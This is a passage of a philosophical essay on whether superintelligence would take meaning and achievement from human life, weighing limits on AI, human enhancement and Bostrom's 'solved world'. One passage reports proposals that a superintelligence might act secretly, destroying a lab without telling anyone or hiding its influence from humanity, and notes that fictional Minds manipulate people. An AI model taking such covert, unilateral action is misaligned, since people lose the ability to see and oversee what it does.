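Limiting AI's role in moral choice may likewise sacrifice little. In *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem*, a Vox essay from December 2025, the philosopher Ruth Chang discusses choices that are hard because no option is best. The essay's example is a woman who wants to become both a nun and a mother. Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which researches how to align AI with what people value, would train AI to say "I don't know" in such cases. Chang expects that such an AI would systematically decline to answer hard choices, and thinks we should want this. She argues that we become who we are by making these choices, and that our sensitivity to values would atrophy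 if machines made them for us.

If Chang is right that in some choices no option is best, we lose nothing when the machine doesn't answer, because it had no better answer to give. But this argument covers only some moral questions. The question of which of two charities saves more lives may well have a right answer, and a superintelligence would probably know it.

Medical research is a harder case, because patients need the results and researchers have built their lives around finding them. Keeping AI out would preserve the researchers' vocation, but patients would die whom it could have saved, so most people would presumably let it in. Limits by domain can therefore help Conti's poets and historians a good deal, but his surgeon very little.

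### Limits by kind

A limit by kind allows AI in every field, but only as a tool that people direct. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gives the most detailed version in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). He would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. To enforce this, he proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, along with strict legal liability for harm.

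Developers could still build systems that lack one of the properties, taking more care the closer a system comes to having all three. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely capable but narrow. A small language model is general but not very capable. Aguirre would also allow "oracles", which answer questions without acting on the answers, and he would let developers combine several limited systems as long as humans could follow what the combination was doing. People would still make the important decisions.

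His reasons are mostly about power and control. He fears that a few companies would absorb much of human activity, that rival states would go to war, and that humans would lose control of AI. He thinks many of these risks would remain even if AI reliably did what its operators wanted. He comes close to the meaning-centred objection when he writes that the future would belong to the machines even if they treated us well. He also told Vox that people who don't worry about existential risk should still worry about an "existentialist risk". But he is open to building more independent systems later, once humanity has the science and the institutions to do so safely, and he hopes they would be like "wise and powerful benefactors". Much of his case for waiting therefore depends on such systems not yet being safe to build.

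In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, proposed a "Scientist AI", also a capable system without goals of its own. His grounds are mainly safety too, but in the Vox essay he gives a reason unrelated to safety. He says that even a god-like intelligence should not decide what we want, because our values come from emotion, empathy and compassion as well as reason. In his view, they are our own truth, so there is no external fact about them that a machine could judge better than we can.

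The loss of meaning is also a direct argument for this design. For someone who wants to take part in discovery, a superhuman agent would be a catastrophe even if it served us perfectly, because it would leave us nothing to do but receive its results. If the machine would replace us because it is an agent, the remedy is to build intelligence without agency. People would then choose the goals and use the machine to help them think.

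But a machine can make human effort unnecessary without having goals. An oracle better than any mathematician would still produce a proof when asked. Conti was using Claude as a tool when it anticipated the conclusions of his article, and he still felt deflated. The availability argument applies to any machine that gives people the result when they ask, including a good enough oracle.

Limits by kind therefore protect the achievements of people who choose and direct, such as deciding which disease to study or founding a school, but not those of people who solve problems. Klainerman's example from mathematics helps to separate the two. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of a certain type solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained when such equations can be solved by studying the symmetries of their solutions. His theory transformed algebra.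 Klainerman expects mathematicians to go on supplying ideas like Galois's, because he doubts that AI can. If it could, a rule against agents would not help, because a mathematician could ask the oracle for the theory.

Capping what AI tools can do, as Aguirre proposes, could protect some of this work, but it would also limit the tools' benefits. In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his essay, he argues that "we may lose surprisingly little". He points out that nuclear physics already has physicists, who need better tools rather than an artificial physicist. He also cites the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. But we can infer little from that about diseases that only a superintelligence could cure. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer and that this is a real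 drawback. He answers that if we wait, almost everyone will still get the benefits eventually, while if we rush, we could lose everything. If we assume that superintelligence would be safe, that risk disappears and only the drawback of waiting remains.

Tools that keep strictly to their tasks may also miss problems that nobody asked them to solve. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, illustrates this with a story in which humans serve a population of ants. The humans do their assigned tasks well, but when the ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether they should respond. They keep doing their tasks while the colonies collapse.

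### Limits by distance

Limiting a powerful AI by keeping it at a distance from people avoids the failure in Conitzer's story. The AI might prevent wars, pandemics or asteroid strikes, but it would not govern people, compete with them or answer their questions. It could be a full superintelligence, and the limit is meant to protect almost every human project, including science.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* contains the best argument for keeping AI at a distance. It quotes a passage by Iain Banks in which the Culture, a fictional civilisation, can satisfy all its desires from within except "the urge not to feel useless". Its people deal with this urge through good works. Its Contact organisation seeks out less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history to help them.

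Yudkowsky thinks good works cannot give the Culture's people what they are missing, because the Minds could do them better and faster. Giving humans "cute little roles" doesn't make them necessary. He also doubts that relieving suffering could be anyone's lasting purpose, since the right way to rescue people is to finish as quickly as possible. Life at home doesn't offer much either. The Culture's games are very complicated but have no enduring consequences. When people want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind helps them instead of telling them to work it out for themselves.

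In Banks's Culture novels, the Minds manipulate people and use them as pawns. Yudkowsky accepts that a better-organised society could outlaw this, but says that meddling is not what bothers him. To show this, he asks whether we would rather live in the same Culture without its Minds. Anyone who would must think that the presence of the Minds is a drawback in itself, however well they behave.

We cannot tell from this question how large that loss is. Someone might prefer the Culture without its Minds but be unwilling to give up even one year of life to remove them. Yudkowsky himself calls the preference highly informative but not conclusive.

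He objects to creating superintelligences near us, on the same playing field, but not to the mere existence of greater minds. He believes the universe is so large that it already contains vast numbers of minds far more impressive than his, and he can live with that. If superintelligences are not kept off our playing field, he says, human-level minds should have a different emotional make-up so that they don't feel overshadowed. He would also make the first superintelligence nonsentient if possible, because creating a new kind of sentient mind cannot be undone. He would leave later decisions about what minds to create to existing people as they grew more intelligent.

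Keeping a superintelligence out of reach is the best available answer to the availability argument. If a civilisation in another galaxy has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician on Earth has no less reason to work on it, because she cannot get the proof. A superintelligence on Earth that refused to help would leave her in a similar position. Access to the answer is what discourages people, and it can be prevented without giving up the machine.

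A commenter on Yudkowsky's post defended the Minds, arguing that people who sought power and glory had destroyed earlier human civilisations, so the Culture needs protection from such people. Minds kept at a distance could still provide that protection, because a system could stop a would-be conqueror without writing symphonies or proving theorems for people.

The Vox essay reaches a similar idea through theology. It borrows the notion of "epistemic distance" from John Hick, a philosopher of religion who held that God deliberately stays out of human affairs to some extent so that people can develop agency and moral character. The essay suggests that an AI should perhaps do the same. It also retells a story from the Talmud in which the other sages outvote Rabbi Eliezer on a point of law and he calls on heaven to prove him right. A heavenly voice agrees with him, but Rabbi Yoshua answers that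 the Torah is not in heaven, and the majority decision stands. Years later the prophet Elijah reports that God smiled and said that his children had triumphed over him.

The sages in this story could ignore the voice because they cared about who had the authority to decide. Such a rule would suit politics and law, where a superintelligence could give its opinion and citizens could vote the other way. It wouldn't suit mathematics, because once a superintelligence has given a proof, mathematicians can't outvote it and go back to looking for one. In fields of discovery, a superintelligence would have to withhold its answers.

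Believers who explain God's distance in this way have to account for children who die of diseases he could have cured, and the designers of a distant superintelligence would face the same problem. If it cures disease from the background, medical researchers lose their work, just as they would if AI were limited to certain domains and medicine were one of them. If it doesn't, patients it could have saved will die.

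A superintelligence might avoid the loss of meaning and achievement by helping in secret. Yudkowsky told Vox that if most people would want a certain laboratory in North Korea destroyed, a superintelligence that had established this should destroy it, perhaps without telling anyone. He suggested that it might act as "silent divine intervention", so that nobody had to choose whether to obey it. interfluidity's *Alignment is the problem of God's love* (2023) considers a wise AI that hides its influence, or even its existence, to protect human dignity, but questions whether this would preserve our free will or only the illusion of it.

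Secret help from a superintelligence would preserve people's sense of achievement without the achievement. If a hidden system corrected every serious mistake in the operating theatre, the surgeon would still believe, wrongly, that her patients' lives depended on her skill. She would resemble Susan Wolf's contented Sisyphus, who feels fulfilled by a task that achieves nothing. If people's success is to depend on them, a superintelligence has to stay out of their work and let them fail at it.

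### The dominance argument

The case for limits over a ban does not have to settle how much achievement is worth. Let A stand for the achievement that survives under a policy and W for the welfare it delivers. Suppose that for some limit

A(limit) ≥ A(ban) and W(limit) > W(ban).

If limiting what AI does protects achievement as well as never building superintelligence would, and produces more welfare, then everyone who thinks more of each is better should prefer the limit, whatever weight they give to the two. This includes people who give achievement lexical priority, meaning that they would not give up any achievement for any amount of welfare. For them, welfare breaks the tie. Economists would say that the limit dominates, because it is at least as good for achievement and better for welfare.

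The argument is strong if a limit protects as much achievement as a ban. If it protects even slightly less, someone who gives achievement lexical priority will choose the ban, and everyone else must weigh the lost achievement against the benefits of superintelligence. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether any real limit would protect as much.

Within a small area, some limits on AI's role are better than a ban in some respects and about as good in the rest. Keeping AI out of sermons and hard choices protects those activities about as well as a ban would, and AI could still do other things, including drudgery that nobody counts as an achievement. Opening medicine to machines may also be a good trade, but it isn't better in every respect, because it improves welfare by giving up the achievements of medical researchers, which a strict enough ban would have kept.

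A supporter of limits can reply that early death destroys achievements too. A cure would let millions of patients finish their projects, and together those projects could easily exceed what the researchers lose. But this reply requires adding up achievements across people, which a conservative like G. A. Cohen would resist because he wants to keep the particular valuable things we have.

A distant guardian that only prevents catastrophes comes closest to being better than a ban in every respect. It would take work from diplomats and epidemiologists but leave nearly everyone else's achievements alone. However, it would improve welfare less than a system that cured diseases. This trade-off seems general. Much of what a superintelligence could give us is what people are now trying to achieve, so a limit that protects achievement almost as well as a ban has to rule out many of the same benefits.

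The comparison also depends on what the ban forbids. A ban on superintelligence alone would allow Suleyman's medical systems, since each would excel only in its own domain. A limit by domain can do better than such a ban on both welfare and achievement. It permits the same systems and also keeps machines out of fields, such as essay-writing, that the ban would leave open to existing AI. A rollback protects more achievement than a limit by domain, so the limit does better only on welfare.

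Defenders of a ban can hardly deny that limiting AI's role would produce more welfare, so they have to argue either that limits would protect achievement less well or that something besides achievement and welfare matters. To support the first claim, they could argue that limits would not last. They could also use the availability argument, that achievement may mean less to people who know that a change in the law could bring superintelligence into their field at any time. A society could also lift a ban, but it would then still have to build the superintelligence.

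They could support the second denial with an argument from The Slow Panic, which replies directly to the proposal that superintelligence should handle medicine and logistics and leave relationships, creative work and politics to us. It argues that people who set such limits would need to understand human flourishing better than the system does. It also argues that even a kind master takes away our freedom. Together, these points suggest a third value, independence from a more capable agent's will, which a ban secures and a limit does not.

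This worry has little force where a parliament sets the limits and can change them, but much more against a distant superintelligence whose restraint nobody could enforce. However, people know they could also remove any limits that a parliament can change, so the availability argument applies most strongly to the limits that best preserve our independence.

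## The case for enhancing humans so that they keep pace

Supporters of human enhancement think superintelligence threatens achievement because of the gap between its abilities and ours. They think we could close that gap by improving ourselves instead of holding machines back, as bans and limits do. Conti's surgeon loses her sense of purpose because a machine operates better than she does. If she could operate as well as the machine, her patients would lose nothing by choosing her.

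Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, calls it notoriously difficult to separate enhancement from therapy, and suggests that vaccinations and the contraceptive pill might be neither. The distinction matters less for keeping pace with superintelligence, because no ordinary treatment would bring a patient anywhere near that level.

A surgeon enhanced to match a superintelligent machine would still not be necessary. A hospital could run as many copies of the machine as it had patients, so nobody would go untreated if she stayed at home. Today a colleague could usually take any one of her cases, but there are rarely enough surgeons to take every case. Enhancement could spare people the experience of being outclassed, but the shortage of skill that makes them needed would end anyway.

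### Danaher's cyborg utopia

John Danaher thinks automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world, because people hand the thinking or the physical work to machines. Cyborgs, hybrids of human and machine, might keep that link. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher grants that cyborgs could keep the "cognitive niche", the position of cleverest species, which gave humans their early evolutionary advantage.

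In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia*, Danaher describes two ways of becoming a cyborg. One is literal fusion, such as a chip wired into the brain. The other comes from the philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks humans are cyborgs by nature because they have always depended on tools. On Clark's view, someone following a figure on Google Maps across a city already forms a joint system with the phone. Danaher thinks the two ways differ in degree.

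One of Danaher's examples is Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna in his skull that turns colours into vibrations he can hear. Danaher admires this because he thinks of a utopia as a society that keeps opening new horizons rather than a fixed blueprint. He argues that space would open many more, since we have explored most of the Earth, while space offers new science, new kinds of art and new political problems, such as how to govern a ship on which several generations will live. He also discusses the philosopher Phil Torres's warning that colonies on different planets would evolve apart and attack each other out of fear, though he suspects that the light years between them would keep them safely apart.

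None of this helps anyone keep pace with machines. Hearing colours does not make Harbisson better than a computer at any hospital or laboratory task. Danaher is much less keen on enhancements that would help people keep pace, which he compares to humanity on steroids. He expects that workers who already compete on education would have to compete on implants too, which perhaps only an elite could afford. He thinks the most likely cyborg worker is a warehouse employee in an exoskeleton, doing an unpleasant, poorly valued job. He adds that philosophers spent years debating mind-enhancing drugs that turned out to bring only minor improvements.

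Most of these worries are about the labour market and would matter less if a superintelligence provided for everyone. The worry about growing dependence on machines would remain, and it raises the question of how much credit an enhanced person deserves. On Gwen Bradford's account, an achievement requires competence. If an implant did a tenth of a mathematician's thinking, we would still credit her with the proof. To match a superintelligence, the implant would probably have to do nearly all of it, and she would start to resemble a passenger who reaches the top of Everest by helicopter.

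A defender can reply that the implant is part of the person, just as her memory is. Clark's view supports this, but it also implies that Conti was a small part of a cyborg when he used Claude, and he felt deflated. A deeper connection might feel different, but it would have to let the person follow and direct the reasoning. Otherwise the implant would merely deliver its results from inside her head.

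### The enhanced rat race

Enhancement could also open gaps between people enhanced at different times. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, supposes that the technology improves as fast as consumer electronics, so that an enhancement looks clunky after five years and embarrassing after ten. People could easily replace an exoskeleton, but other enhancements would be hard to update. Parents choose an embryo only once. Some brain implants may work only if surgeons fit them in early childhood, while the brain is adaptable, which is why audiologists recommend cochlear implants for deaf children as early as possible. Surgery on adults can do damage that rules out later improvements.

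Each generation would then be ahead for only a few years before falling behind for decades. Sparrow estimates that people now spend 20 to 30 years at their peak relative to others. In an "enhanced rat race" this might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which younger people would have powers their elders could never acquire. Paying for everyone's enhancements wouldn't solve the problem, because the state would have to update the whole population every few years. Sparrow concludes that it might be rational to prohibit some enhancements, even ones that benefit people in absolute terms.

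He accepts that the problem would be tolerable if progress took decades, since the old already give way to the young. But to keep pace with AI, people need enhancement to improve about as fast as AI does. At that speed, the newest generation would keep up for a while, but everyone older would become obsolete. Slower enhancement would spare people this rat race but leave them behind the machines.

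### The eudaimonic rate

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that people now alive should grow into something like the Culture's Minds at a "eudaimonic rate". The proposal is meant for people who would not have to compete. He gives no figure for the rate, but *Complex Novelty*, an earlier essay in the same series, describes what would set its lower limit. People who lived for centuries without becoming more intelligent would accumulate more memories than they could connect, so they would have to grow fast enough to fit what they learned into larger concepts. He still expects some sadness, because people would always outgrow their current minds before exploring more than a tiny part of what those minds could enjoy.

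Growth could not continue at a constant percentage forever. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky half-jokingly assumes that stronger pleasure needs a greater mass of chemicals in the brain, and calculates that this mass could grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁷ before it collapsed into a black hole. At 10 per cent a year, that would take less than 1,200 years. Digital minds could go on for longer, and a limit a thousand years away is hardly a reason to reject the proposal.

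A reader commenting under *Amputation of Destiny* argues that if people choose how fast their intelligence grows, at least one of six billion will want to grow "really really fast". That person will become a Mind and make everybody else's efforts superfluous, so humans will be overshadowed by one of their own instead of by a computer. The reader adds that it would be odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others are not ready for it.

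Yudkowsky replied that he had thought of this and sees it as a coordination problem, because if your neighbours can grow as fast as they like, you may have to grow faster than you want just to keep up. He suggests that a "singleton", a single authority that nobody can overrule, could either fence off people who grew too fast or slow down their experience of time, so that each person grew at a rate that felt right while everyone's abilities rose at the same pace in calendar time.

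Both solutions require something powerful enough to control every enhanced person, and only a superintelligence or a very strong world government seems capable of that. The proposal therefore moves restrictions from machines to people, whose freedom matters in a way that software's may not. Another comment points out that people living at different speeds could no longer mix easily, so society would split according to who could talk to whom. The same comment says that if everyone had to stay at the same level, nobody could stand out except by luck or earlier fame. This complaint is weaker because, on Bradford's account, an achievement must be difficult for the person who does it but needn't surpass anyone else's.

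### Whether harder tasks would run out

If difficulty is relative to the person, enhancement changes which tasks count as achievements rather than making achievement impossible. An enhanced person would get no credit for much that is impressive now, just as most adults get none for tying their shoelaces. The Philosopher describes the objection that running 100 metres in under ten seconds is an achievement only because human legs are slow, and answers that advocates of enhancement do not want a life without limits. This answer seems right if people find new tasks at their new limits.

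Enhanced climbers might run out of challenges. Everest is the highest mountain on Earth, so once people could climb it easily, they would have to invent handicaps or go to Mars, where Olympus Mons is about two and a half times as high. Intellectual work looks more promising, but its challenges aren't obviously endless either. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky notes that people learn general ideas from solving their first Rubik's Cube, such as using a sequence of moves that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. They learn much less from a larger cube. More intelligent people would use up such ideas sooner because they learn faster.

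He replies that greater intelligence also makes new problems accessible. A chimpanzee can amuse itself for a lifetime with tasks that would bore us, but it could probably never understand a Rubik's Cube. Humans have far more ways to have fun than chimpanzees do. The problems that matter lie between the trivial and the impossible, and that range moves as we become more intelligent.

He supports this with the Busy Beaver problem, which concerns Turing machines, simple model computers that follow a table of rules. The problem is to find the most steps a machine with a given number of states can take before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. For one to four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five, the answer is 47,176,870, which mathematicians suspected for decades and an online collaboration proved in 2024. No single method can find the answer for every number of states.

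The example can test how far enhancement would use up hard problems. The number of machines with *n* states is

(4*n* + 4)²ⁿ,

which comes to about 63 trillion for five states and 230 quadrillion for six. Suppose a mathematician needs five years to settle the five-state problem, and an enhancement then makes her a thousand times faster. The five-state problem would now take her less than two days, so it is no longer much of an achievement. The six-state problem has about 3,700 times as many machines. Even if each one were no harder to analyse than before, which is very optimistic, she would need about 18 years. A second thousandfold enhancement would cut the 18 years to a week, but the seven-state problem would then take her more than 90 years.

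There is no shortage of difficult problems, but it is less clear that they are worth solving. Yudkowsky concedes that few people would want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines. One commenter asks what use it would be to solve the problem for 254 states, and compares endless theorem-proving to the labour of Sisyphus. Another doubts that there are enough natural problems for everyone in an enhanced population, meaning problems that nobody invented just to provide a challenge.

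Medicine is the clearest case of a field where enhanced humans could run out of important problems. There is a limited number of human diseases, and enhanced doctors would cure them all sooner. Their achievements would be very valuable while the diseases lasted, but afterwards the doctors would need something else to do. Mathematics and art may never run out of problems, because new work raises new questions, but hardly anyone's life depends on the answers.

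A superintelligence would make the problem worse. By the time the enhanced mathematician turned to six states, the superintelligence might already have the answer, or have established that it couldn't find one. She could still struggle and show skill, which is all that Bradford's account requires, but to discover something new she would have to be about as capable as the machine. Enhancement keeps achievements difficult without machines having to hold back, but only people at the frontier would still produce important results.

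### Agar's objection

Even if enhanced people had plenty of hard and worthwhile tasks, those tasks might mean nothing to us. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people who became posthuman, with abilities far beyond the human range, would lose access to things they now value as humans. Different species might value different things. A father who loves his children, his football club and the novel he is writing has no obvious reason to look forward to becoming someone who cares about none of them.

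Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher replies that losing what we now value is not the same as losing what is valuable. We would exchange one set of goods for another, which might be desirable if the new goods were better. Some advocates of enhancement go further, such as the philosopher John Harris, who according to Levin's *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical* (2024) sees nothing problematic in ceasing to be human.

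Nick Bostrom has tried to show that we can already see the appeal of an enhanced life. In a passage quoted in Danaher's essay, he imagines your 170th birthday. You feel stronger than ever, you have invented new forms of art, and you listen to music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. This partly answers Agar, since anyone who loves music now can understand wanting better music. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller thinks Bostrom's comparison treats Mozart as good only until a better composer comes along, and that the desire for enhancement therefore teaches people to despise what they have.

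Danaher answers that people could value the new goods for their own sake too. But he admits that this may miss Hauskeller's point about the attitude behind enhancement. People who always want the next improvement may never be satisfied with any of them.

Agar's argument is much more persuasive against a sudden change than a slow one. Few adults think it was a disaster that they stopped loving toy trains, partly because a good deal survived the change at every stage. At the eudaimonic rate, people could check at each step whether they still cared about their friends and their work. Slow change is less reassuring to people who want human scholarship and poetry to continue in their present form. If all the scholars became posthumans with other interests, the tradition would end just as surely as if machines had taken it over.

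### Objectors who also reject enhancement

Some people who make the meaning-centred objection could not accept enhancement as a compromise. Bill McKibben wrote *Enough* largely against genetic enhancement, and Leon Kass defends our mortality as well as our place as the cleverest beings. If they are right that meaning depends on confronting our limits, raising those limits threatens it whether the extra ability is in a computer or in our own heads.

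This is a problem for anyone who borrows their arguments against superintelligence and then recommends enhancement. The two positions fit together only if the objection is to being surpassed, since someone with that objection alone can welcome a cleverer humanity, provided that it grows together. If the objection is to a life without struggle, the question is whether enhanced lives would still contain any. A comment under *Continuous Improvement* criticizes McKibben for jumping from the value of challenge to giving up the technology without considering whether a posthuman life could include the right sort of challenge.

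Conti's position on enhancement is less clear. He complains that machines leave people with nothing to contribute, and enhancement could help with that. But he also values a shared human culture that has developed over centuries, and G. A. Cohen's conservatism would give him a reason to protect it from cleverer humans as well as from machines.

### Implants, embryos and the speed of AI

Enhancement technology has so far done little for healthy people. In 2025 and 2026, brain implants were still experimental, and surgeons fitted them mainly in people with paralysis or other serious conditions to let them control a computer or communicate. The implants greatly benefit these patients, but they restore abilities and don't raise anyone above the ordinary human range. Danaher said in the podcast, around the time his book came out, that he saw interesting experiments and proofs of concept but nothing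 truly transformative.

Companies also offer to rank embryos by genetic scores, including scores for intelligence. The likely gain is small, because parents can choose only among the embryos they have. Suppose a score explains a tenth of the variation in IQ across the population. The variance of the score among siblings is about half as large, and the best of ten embryos lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points, the expected gain is

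1.54 × 15 × √(0.10 / 2) ≈ 5 IQ points.

Selecting from a hundred embryos raises IQ by only about eight points. Even a much better polygenic score would leave the children within or near the existing human range.

Children selected as embryos would also take a long time to grow up. Danaher estimates that training a person for the workplace takes 20 to 30 years, and argues from this that machines may learn new tasks faster than people can retrain for them. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would start work around 2050. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and two years later one of the company's models reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. If AI keeps advancing at anything like that pace, several generations of systems will have appeared before the child learns to read.

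An implant that enhanced adults would work faster than selection, since nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. But no such implant exists, and Sparrow's problem with updates might apply to it. *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* (Danaher, 2023) warns supporters of enhancement against unrealistic faith that technology will rescue us from our natural condition, partly because it may never do so.

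### Enhancement before and after superintelligence

People who want enhancement instead of superintelligence would therefore need to stop AI for a very long time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose something similar for safety reasons, with a treaty and a team of genetically engineered geniuses, though Yudkowsky has doubted that there will be enough time to produce them.

If superintelligence would already be safe, there is no need to enhance researchers to make it safe. The plan is also a step towards superintelligence, so it would not satisfy someone who never wants it built. It would give a few researchers an extraordinary achievement, but everyone else would still face the loss of meaning and achievement that the objection describes.

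One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* would rather make all of humanity wiser before building superintelligence, and accepts that this could take generations. Another replies that reliably friendly AI might be easier to produce than reliably friendly people, since we have been trying to produce the latter for at least 4,000 years. If we assume that superintelligence would be safe, this reply no longer matters much. The delay still matters, because people who die in the meantime lose whatever superintelligence could have done for them.

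Enhancement could come much sooner if a superintelligence designed it. The superintelligence could develop implants that people could safely update, offer them to everyone at once and enforce a common rate of enhancement. People would not have earned their new abilities, but this need not devalue what they did with them, since nobody earns their genes or upbringing either.

Enhancement of this kind would be part of a decision to build superintelligence and could not be an alternative to it. It also would not close the gap by itself, because a superintelligence that kept improving would stay ahead of people who grew at a comfortable pace. The superintelligence would have to stop improving or stay out of their work, as Yudkowsky's plan requires. People's achievements would depend on that restraint while they spent centuries catching up.

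## The case for building superintelligence and finding meaning elsewhere

Other people would build superintelligence without asking it to hold back, and would look for meaning in whatever it left them. They claim either that meaning would survive, or that it would shrink but people would gain enough in health, length of life and happiness to make up for it. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, though an objector has to answer them separately. The discouragement of Conti's surgeon is evidence against the first claim, but it doesn't show whether her patients' recovery is worth more than her sense of purpose.

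### What a solved world takes away

Nick Bostrom has defended versions of both claims. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and that people use it well. People could then reshape their own nature, and human effort would serve no practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". He asks what anyone in such a "solved world" would live for. Bostrom said on the Clearer Thinking podcast (*The path to utopia*, 2024) that he wasn't trying to sell utopia.

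In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks a good leisure culture could deal with it by teaching people to enjoy hobbies, sport, art, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy is the loss of any practical reason to do things, even for our own benefit.

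Past economic growth is a poor guide to whether people would still work after superintelligence. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates that we work only perhaps 25 per cent less, because we took most of the gains as consumption, partly to outdo our neighbours. Such rivalry could continue. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* expects land and status goods to stay scarce after superintelligence. But people could not get ahead of their rivals by working harder, because nobody would pay for their labour when machines did the job better and more cheaply.

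Deep redundancy extends to private life. We would not need to exercise to stay fit or study to gain knowledge if tiny robots could condition our bodies while we slept and a machine could edit knowledge straight into our brains. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* adds shopping and parenting to the activities that could lose their purpose. A machine might well identify our tastes, and our children's needs, better than we do.

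Klainerman took comfort in family and friendship, but Bostrom is less sure of them, because friends need us partly for conversation and support, and that need would fade if machines became better company. He leaves open whether preferring human company is sound or just a habit of people who grew up without the alternative. Still, few people love a friend for being the best company available, so friendships could last even if that need faded.

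### What remains

Bostrom then asks what could still be good in such a world, starting with what would be easiest to secure. According to The Independent, he describes five sources of value, which he calls "rings of defence" against futility.

A superintelligence could supply pleasure in almost any amount. Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly and that it may be the most important value. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes this pleasure as more like a walk in the woods at sunrise, with the joy of a first child's birth added, than the addict on a dirty mattress that critics tend to picture. The same engineering could produce the feeling of meaning, which some people already report after taking MDMA. But on Susan Wolf's view, feeling fulfilled would not be enough, because the gods could make Sisyphus feel fulfilled without making his life meaningful.

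Richness of experience, which Bostrom calls "experience texture", means taking pleasure in something that deserves attention, such as a beautiful object, a truth or a good person. He compares it to the traditional idea of heaven as the contemplation of God. People with enhanced minds could appreciate art that nobody alive today could follow, and could understand the science that machines had finished. Bernard Williams would expect them to get bored after a few centuries, and Bostrom is unsure whether interesting art would run out. But Bostrom replies that humbler pleasures renew themselves, so a person's 162,330th cup of tea, at the age of 200, may be as good as one from a century before. This may answer Williams, but drinking tea doesn't make the kind of contribution that Conti wanted people to make.

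Activities done for their own sake offer exertion and skill as well as contemplation. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer imagines a British aristocrat with no tenants to look after, who walks his dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire, and observes that nobody accuses such a man of faking his happiness.

Many activities need a goal, and people can make one up. Golfers try to get the ball into eighteen holes for no reason outside the game, and they rule out carrying it there. Bostrom calls such goals "artificial purposes", and a superintelligence could design far more absorbing ones. The reviewer doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could work out from a weightlifter's genes and training how much she would lift in two years' time, a competition would have little suspense. She would still have to lift the weight, though. On Gwen Bradford's account, an achievement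 needs difficulty and competence but not suspense, so complete knowledge would harm spectators more than athletes.

Ties to culture and other people are the most promising of the five. If Anna cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants her to do something herself, then she has a real purpose that she cannot hand to a machine. Bostrom thinks subtler versions of this are common. A tradition doesn't continue if robots perform its rituals, and a couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding may feel let down if software wrote the speech.

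These cases are the best reply to the availability argument, which depends on a machine always being able to supply the same result or a better one. A machine can write a better speech than the bride's brother, but it can't supply a speech that he wrote. When who produced the result is part of the result, human effort still affects whether anyone gets it.

The weakness is that some of these needs would be artificial. The reviewer finds it gimmicky for one person to pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest. And if people could edit their own desires, Ben could delete his wish at any time, so Anna's effort would matter only because he chose to keep it. The dead cannot change their wishes. If your grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, a machine cannot fulfill that hope for you, because it is not her descendant. Most ties fall in between. A friend who would rather hear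 from you than from a machine could delete that preference, but did not adopt it to keep you busy.

Bostrom suspects that there are more reasons of this kind than we notice, and compares them to stars hidden by daylight. Once nobody had to fight hunger or injustice, people could give more weight to honouring ancestors or to the shape of a life as a whole. This is speculative, but it fits Wolf's example of the mother and the costume, where honouring what she loves is the hardest part to delegate. The reviewer adds politics, which Bostrom barely discusses. People would still have to decide, for example, whether to allow places where a climber who fell could not call a machine for help.

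### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom accepts that the transition to superintelligence might require us to give up some values or rethink them fundamentally. People now take pride in supporting a family or doing something useful for society, and much of that pride would disappear. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer can't see how anyone in the solved world could make a unique contribution that changes the lives of many living people, but he consoles himself that most of us make no such contribution now.

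Most people never change society, but that consolation overlooks how others depend on them. Passengers need the bus driver, patients need the nurse, and a family may need a father's wages. In a solved world, nobody would need them for these things. The loss would affect people with ordinary ambitions, as well as the poets and scientists whom objectors usually mention.

According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. If human effort is redundant, nobody can meet this condition. Bostrom acknowledges this, then asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good, which a solved world would make easier. He then proposes his own theory, on which meaning comes from a purpose that encompasses much of one's life and lies beyond it. This theory does not require anyone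 to produce anything. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never systematically defends it against its rivals.

Meaning that comes from love, ritual, appreciation and play could plausibly survive superintelligence, but meaning that comes from giving people something they would otherwise lack would not. How much a person lost would depend on the life she had built. A retired grandmother might hardly notice the change, while a cancer researcher could lose most of what she had organised her days around for thirty years.

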